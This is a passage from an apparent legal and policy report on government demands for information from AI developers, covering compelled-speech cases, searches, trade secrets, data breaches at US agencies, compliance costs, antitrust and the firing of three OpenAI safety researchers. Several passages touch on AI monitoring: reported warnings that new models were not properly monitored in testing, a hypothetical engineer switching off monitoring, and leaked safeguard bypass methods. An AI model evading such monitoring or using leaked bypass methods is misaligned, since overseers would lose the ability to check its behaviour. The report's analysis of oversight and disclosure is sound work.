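*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the *Zauderer* rule. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. The majority added that it was not questioning the legality of factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

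xAI cites *NIFLA* as a reason for strict scrutiny. The case is less helpful to it than that suggests, since the Supreme Court found that the clinics' notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny. AB 2013 also concerns the developer's own product and lets the developer choose its words. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California in the appeal, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It notes that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison at the February hearing, when they were arguing that the information was a trade secret.

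Bernal used intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* except to misleading advertisements. The nonprofit points out that the Ninth Circuit has already applied it more broadly, in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about safety notices for mobile phones. If the appeals judges follow that decision, they may apply a more lenient test than Bernal did. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for lenient review of accurate disclosures about products.

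xAI has stronger support in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech, because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on contested political questions. This could matter for AI safety reports. The time at which a model entered somebody's server is a fact. A developer's view of what counts as "harmful manipulation" is closer to the opinions in *X Corp.*, so a law that demands such views is easier to challenge.

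### Document demands and surprise inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, but it places few limits on demands for documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier court decree. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law, but that its demand must be within its authority, reasonably specific, and reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

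A request for the six months of misuse logs in the earlier example would probably meet this standard, although the text of users' private messages has separate legal protection. A demand for every document the company holds about safety might be too vague. Courts accept a fairly low standard because a company can ask a judge to narrow the demand before it faces punishment.

Inspections are different because officials choose what to look at and the company has no time to object. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that let the police read hotels' guest registers on demand. A hotelier who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because hoteliers could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they had to comply. It noted that the police could guard a register while a hotelier objected, or get a warrant without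 telling the hotelier in advance.

There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries, in which owners can expect little privacy. The Supreme Court counted only four in *Patel*: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Even in these industries, the law must limit what officials may inspect and when.

### Why a company cannot plead the Fifth

The Fifth Amendment also protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Companies have lacked this protection since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). The Supreme Court reasoned that a state creates a corporation by granting it a charter, and therefore keeps the right to check whether it has obeyed the law. The court added in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that most of the evidence of corporate crime is in company records, so prosecutors could rarely prove such crimes if companies could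 withhold those records.

Braswell, the president of two small companies, had to hand over their records even though they might incriminate him. But prosecutors could not use the fact that he personally had produced them as evidence against him. Employees also keep their own right to silence. An engineer who switched off the monitoring before a dangerous test could refuse to explain why if the answer might expose them to prosecution. The company would still have to produce the test logs, and if investigators sent it written questions, it would have to find someone who could answer without incriminating themselves.

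OpenAI therefore could not have refused California's subpoena on this ground. EU competition law gives companies slightly more protection, since it lets them decline to admit a violation directly.

### The limits applied to three demands

Suppose a state requires a developer to publish a summary of its training data, send officials a confidential report after an incident, and let inspectors in without warning to examine a model's weights.

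| | Published summary of training data | Confidential incident report | Surprise inspection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking of trade secrets | Possible if the summary is detailed, because publication cannot be undone | Unlikely while officials keep the report secret | Unlikely if inspectors only look, but copies add risk |
| Compelled speech | The main dispute in xAI's case | Probably allowed if it asks for facts | Little risk, because the developer makes no statement |
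| Search | Little risk | Probably allowed under *Morton Salt* | Probably unlawful without a warrant or prior review |

Confidential incident reports are the disclosure requirement safest from constitutional challenge. The developer's secret keeps its value because competitors never see it, and the report can be limited to a few facts about a defined event, as under SB 53. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that marked a passage as a trade secret, relying on the state's promise of confidentiality, could claim compensation if officials later published it.

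A published summary is riskier, and more detail increases the risk. A state could reduce the risk by accepting broad categories, like those in OpenAI's summary, and by letting developers send sensitive details to officials in confidence. But consumers learn less from broad categories, so a company could more easily argue that the law does not advance the state's interest.

A surprise inspection without a warrant is the hardest to defend. A legislature could try to remove the need for a warrant by declaring frontier AI a closely regulated industry, but AI lacks alcohol's long history of regulation. Getting a warrant is simpler. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspectors, an agency doesn't need evidence that the company broke the law if it can show that it chose the site under a reasonable, neutral plan. A judge can issue the warrant without warning the developer.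 An inspection with a warrant would probably be easier to defend than a law forcing the developer to publish a detailed list of its data sources.

Inspectors could also give the developer time to object without losing the evidence. They could record the weights file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and order the developer to preserve the file until a judge had ruled.

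### What the courts have not settled

It is unclear whether a confidential report to the government counts as compelled speech. People file tax returns and companies file accident reports, and no one seriously claims a First Amendment right to refuse. A confidential report also does not make the company spread a message to the public. But the Supreme Court has said that freedom of speech covers facts a speaker would rather not state, and it has not exempted facts stated to an official.

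*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) shows that requiring disclosure to the government can violate the First Amendment even when the information is meant to stay confidential. California required charities to give it the names of their major donors in confidence, then accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it could discourage people from supporting a cause. A report about a model's behaviour does not expose anyone's political associations, so the case probably offers limited help to AI developers.

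The closest case is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to report information about their prices to a state agency. The agency publishes the information except for trade secrets, and can publish even those if it finds the public interest requires it. Two of the three judges upheld the reporting duty. The third, Judge Bea, thought that making companies disclose their pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. He agreed with the others on trade secrets, because Oregon's public-interest exception had long given companies notice not to expect absolute secrecy.

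Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reads the decision as reserving strict scrutiny for reports that require a political or ideological statement, but says it is unclear which lower standard applies to other reports. The drug makers' association PhRMA (2026) says in its petition to the Supreme Court that the standard is intermediate scrutiny. Because Oregon publishes much of what it receives, the case did not decide how to treat a report that stays entirely confidential.

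The Supreme Court may take up the question. In its petition, PhRMA also asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). If they cannot, as PhRMA says the Ninth Circuit held, each new AI law would weaken developers' claims to secrecy by making their industry more regulated. Oregon responds in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the decision merely applied settled law to particular facts.

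xAI filed its own brief in the case in March. On 22 June the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view, which it does in only about a dozen cases a term, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. Morgan, whose organisation litigates for business interests, takes this as a sign that the justices are thinking about hearing the case.

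Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that subjecting all compelled disclosures to strict scrutiny would put nearly every disclosure law at risk, including those unrelated to AI. The courts could rule for xAI without going that far, for example by finding that AB 2013 demands more detail than consumers can use. Such a ruling would pose little threat to incident-reporting requirements, because officials who investigate accidents can use technical details that most consumers cannot.

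## What the duties cost in secrecy, competition and innovation

Even if a duty to disclose is constitutional, its harms can outweigh its benefits. Hackers have broken into government databases of company secrets, so companies that give secrets to the government run a real risk of having them stolen. It is much less certain that reporting duties slow AI research, because nobody seems to have measured the effect.

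### Break-ins at two US agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises American companies and other federal agencies on keeping hackers out. In January 2024, a hacker broke into CISA's own Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants had used to file security information with the government. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the intruder installed a program on an Ivanti device to run commands remotely, and returned to it several times over two days. Days earlier, CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same Ivanti product.

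The tool held lists of dangerous chemicals and their quantities, assessments of each plant's weak points, and descriptions of its locks and alarms. It also held the names and birth dates of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA found no evidence that the hacker took any of this. The data was encrypted, and the hacker could not reach the keys.

The press reported the incident in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA did not formally notify the plants until 20 June, almost five months after it discovered the intrusion (CISA, 2024). If the hacker had obtained a plant's security plan, the plant could have kept relying on that plan all that time.

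CISA was also keeping data it may no longer have needed. Congress had let the chemical programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but six months later the tool still held personal details dating back to December 2015. Collecting less data protects people from theft, but it can make them harder to reach afterwards. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it checked, so it had to ask the plants to warn them.

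The second break-in did lead to losses. In 2016 a hacker entered EDGAR, the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and took test filings. Companies can send these in advance to check that the system will process the real ones, and some contained unpublished earnings figures. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders used the stolen files to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

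The SEC detected the breach in 2016 but did not discover the suspicious trades until August 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, did not learn of the breach until that month, shortly after he took the job. Clayton (2019) wrote in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, "No system can be entirely safe from a cyber intrusion."

Nobody had required those companies to put real figures in a test filing. An AI regulator could have the same problem if developers attached raw logs to a form that asked for a one-page description, so the form should tell developers not to attach them.

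Two cases are too few to show how often government databases leak. Hackers break into companies too, so the relevant risk is the one a second copy adds. If the developer and the regulator each had a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, sharing the information would raise the chance of at least one breach from 2% to just under 4%.

The harm from a leak would depend on what the regulator held. Earnings figures are worthless to a thief once the company publishes them, but a method for getting past a model's safeguards stays dangerous until developers fix the weakness, and nobody can recall stolen model weights. The short incident reports that California requires would do much less damage.

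### Ways to keep less in government hands

| Method | What a hacker could take from the government | What investigators could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing on the company's premises | Investigators' notes | Records the company does not show them |
| Summaries | The summaries | Facts the company leaves out or has not noticed |
| Minimal collection | A small set of records | Evidence outside that set, if the company deletes it |
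| Secure room with an offline computer | Very little over the internet, though an insider could still steal records | Patterns that need software the room does not have |

Summaries take the least work to provide and are the easiest method to abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the letters that House Democrats sent in August 2026. In his reply to OpenAI, Rep. Greg Casar called its response "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

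*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casar and 19 colleagues wrote again on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI's answer of 31 August had not mentioned these warnings, perhaps because the company thought the question did not cover them, so members of Congress could not have learned of them from its summary.

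Viewing records on a company's premises protects secrets better than copying them, but the company can limit what visitors see. For example, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed OpenAI's models after the break-in. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of their audit and given them data on only one week of the agents' operation. The groups had no legal right to data from the other weeks, but an official with binding power could have insisted on seeing it.

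Britain made such an arrangement work reasonably well with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, engineers with British security clearance examined Huawei's source code at a centre in Banbury, and a board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published yearly reports. Although Huawei owned and paid for the centre, the board said in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because the engineers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. AI investigators would likewise need to confirm that the model they test is the one customers use.

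US courts use secure rooms in patent cases. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, the other side's experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only limited portions. This arrangement suits source code or a set of internal emails, but investigators would need search software to examine six months of misuse logs, and someone would have to install it beforehand.

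It seems best for investigators to collect as little data as possible at first, as long as they also order the company to preserve everything else. For the misuse logs, a regulator could take away only the totals and the anonymised sample suggested earlier, while the developer kept the full set. If the sample raised doubts, investigators could read more in a secure room. The EU's rules already limit officials to data that is "strictly necessary", but officials can safely ask for little at first only if a preservation order protects the rest.

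### Secrets that reach competitors

A rival company can request a regulator's files under a public-records law. In *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), the law professor Margaret Kwoka examined request logs from several US agencies and found that commercial requesters made most of the requests at some, including the Food and Drug Administration. Agencies are supposed to remove trade secrets before releasing files, but an official may not recognise which details of an AI test would help another developer.

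California's exemption for incident reports prevents this, but the public then sees only the state's yearly summary of the reports, so that summary has to be reasonably detailed.

Outside experts can also take a company's secrets with them if they later join a rival. A waiting period like the one Uuk proposed for the EU's experts would reduce that risk too.

### Fixed costs and size thresholds

Answering a regulator costs a small company almost as much as a large one, because both have to hire lawyers, search their records and check the answer. Suppose a request takes 500 hours of lawyers' time at $450 an hour and 750 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, for a total of $300,000. That is 3% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million, which could be its whole profit, and 0.003% for a firm that takes in $10 billion. Even if the larger firm had to search many more records and spent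 ten times as much, the total would be only 0.03% of its revenue.

The burden grows when several authorities ask about the same event, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. Five separate requests at $300,000 each would cost the small firm 15% of its revenue. If the authorities agreed on one set of questions, the firm could answer once and send each of them a copy.

Small firms therefore have a reasonable complaint, as Korean start-ups did about being investigated, but it has little to do with frontier models. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At $4 per chip-hour, that costs about $110 million, so a developer that trains such a model can also afford to spend $300,000 on an answer.

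Legislators usually protect small firms with a threshold. SB 53 reserves some of its duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom the request in the example would cost at most 0.06% of revenue. Thresholds are simple, and most companies can tell which side they are on. But they measure size, which is an imperfect guide to danger:

- A laboratory that investors fund with billions of dollars may have no revenue, in which case the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not count it as "large".
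- A specialised biology model can be dangerous with far less training than a general-purpose one. Biden's order dealt with this by setting a lower threshold for such models.
- A small deployer may hold the only logs that show what went wrong, as in the earlier example of the financial advisory firm.

Companies may also stay just below a threshold on purpose. French firms take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just under that size. An AI developer could similarly stop training shortly before reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

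Size thresholds make more sense for standing reports than for questions after an incident. Every company whose system was involved in serious harm should have to answer, whatever its size, but a regulator could start with a short list of written questions. If answering them cost $10,000, a firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue.

The government could also pay some of the companies' costs of complying. When US investigators obtain customers' records from a bank or an email provider, federal law generally requires them to reimburse the company's reasonable costs. A similar rule for small AI companies would discourage officials from asking for more than they need, though it would take money from agencies that are already short of staff.

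### Antitrust risk when developers share safety information

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), the Supreme Court held that box makers had broken the law by exchanging price information, even though they had not agreed to charge the same prices. Courts usually judge whether an exchange of information is illegal by its likely effect on competition.

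A warning about a flaw in a model's safeguards is unlikely to raise prices or reduce output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2015 Congress passed a law, with an expiry date, that exempted such sharing from antitrust law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could rely on similar reasoning when they exchange information about vulnerabilities. They would need more care when sharing information about dangerous capabilities, because competitors may also learn about a coming product from a description of what an unreleased model can do.

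An agreement to limit what companies build is riskier. Before OpenAI fired him, the safety researcher Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments not to develop models that people cannot monitor. He did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The safety purpose of such an agreement might not protect it in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

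A duty to report to the government avoids much of this problem. A developer that files an incident report because the law requires it has not made an agreement with a competitor, and the regulator can warn other developers without naming the source. Companies planning a voluntary scheme can ask the Justice Department's antitrust division whether it would challenge their plan. The answer takes time, so this works for a permanent arrangement but not for an urgent warning.

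### What studies have measured about innovation

No published study appears to have measured the effect of SB 53 or of the EU's information requests on AI research. The laws are too new, and there may always be too few frontier developers for a good statistical comparison. The Trump administration's argument that Biden's reporting duty held back American AI is therefore an assertion, as is the opposite claim that safety reporting helps innovation by making the public trust AI.

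Research on other disclosure duties gives mixed results:

| Study | What changed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* | European firms had to publish their accounts | Less innovation overall, and more of it in a few large firms |
| Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), *Patent Publication and Innovation* | A US law made most patent applications public about two years sooner | Ideas spread faster, with signs of less duplicated research |
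| Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* | Smaller US companies could send draft share-offering documents to the SEC in confidence | About 21 more share offerings a year, a rise of 25% |
| Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* | The EU's privacy law took effect | About a third of apps left Google's app store, and new arrivals fell by half |

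The study of published accounts is the best evidence that disclosure can discourage innovation. The researchers attributed the fall in innovation to firms revealing valuable information to competitors and other outsiders. A confidential report to a regulator does not reveal such information to competitors unless it leaks. The patent study suggests that publication can also help other inventors. But patent holders receive a legal monopoly in return for publishing, and AI developers would get nothing comparable for an incident report.

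The share-offering study examined the closest equivalent to a confidential reporting duty. Biotechnology and drug companies, which have valuable secrets to protect, increased their offerings the most. This supports letting companies report in confidence. But the same Act relaxed several other requirements, so the researchers could not attribute the whole increase to confidentiality. Companies also still had to publish the documents before selling shares.

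The privacy law is a poor comparison for a duty to answer investigators' questions, although opponents of AI regulation often cite it. The law restricts what companies may do with personal data, whereas a duty to answer questions does not limit what a developer may build. The app study is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of broad regulation than about those of a duty to give information.

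None of these studies measured how much work a developer loses when its best engineers stop to answer a regulator. The loss could be significant in a field that moves as fast as AI, especially if the same engineers fix safety problems. A regulator could measure it with little effort by asking each company to record the hours it spent on a request.

### Whether staff write less down

Fear of investigators can change how employees communicate. Starting in 2008, Google set its internal chats to delete after 24 hours by default, and it trained staff to avoid words that might look bad in an antitrust case. In *United States v. Google* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google still lost because plenty of written evidence remained.

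British officials seem to have reacted less to their country's freedom of information law, which lets anyone request government records. Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010), in *Does FOI Work?*, found little evidence that the law had made civil servants write less down. Officials may have had weaker reasons to hide things than Google's staff, whose company faced large lawsuits, and AI developers' position is closer to Google's.

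Software records what a model did in a test, so much of the evidence in an AI investigation does not depend on staff being candid. Staff messages depend on it more, and they are often the only evidence of why managers went ahead despite a warning. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but that law does not require anyone to write the messages in the first place.

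A better remedy would be to require a few specific records, such as a signed decision for each release or high-risk test, with the reasons for it and any staff objections. An engineer who had objected would want the objection on file, even if the company's lawyers did not. Investigators might still need people to speak to them without fear of punishment, and an accident board is attractive because it allows this.

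Legal compulsion can also make people more open. An employee takes a personal risk by volunteering a document to an outsider, but is following the law if a legal order requires it. Companies sometimes ask investigators for a subpoena so that they can share material without breaking a promise of confidentiality.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

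OpenAI wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publicly link the firings to METR. The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

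The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and his colleagues say the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

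Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information to the press about whether people could monitor OpenAI's newest models.

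The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has good reason to stop employees from sending model designs to outsiders, and it may have evidence it cannot publish. But OpenAI has not said which policy each person broke, and Korbak's account, if accurate, suggests that his contact with METR was at least part of the reason. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, because they may have contained the proof that either side needs.

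The researchers say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and fear that OpenAI will use the episode as a reason to give outside auditors less access. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The case shows how exposed employees can be when a company voluntarily invites an evaluator in and the rules are unclear. It is not evidence that compulsion makes staff less candid, because no government had compelled the researchers to speak to METR. A developer could reduce the risk to employees by writing down, before an evaluation starts, what staff may share, through which channels, and who can approve exceptions. If a regulator ordered the evaluation, it could set those rules in the order and forbid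 the company to punish anyone who followed them.
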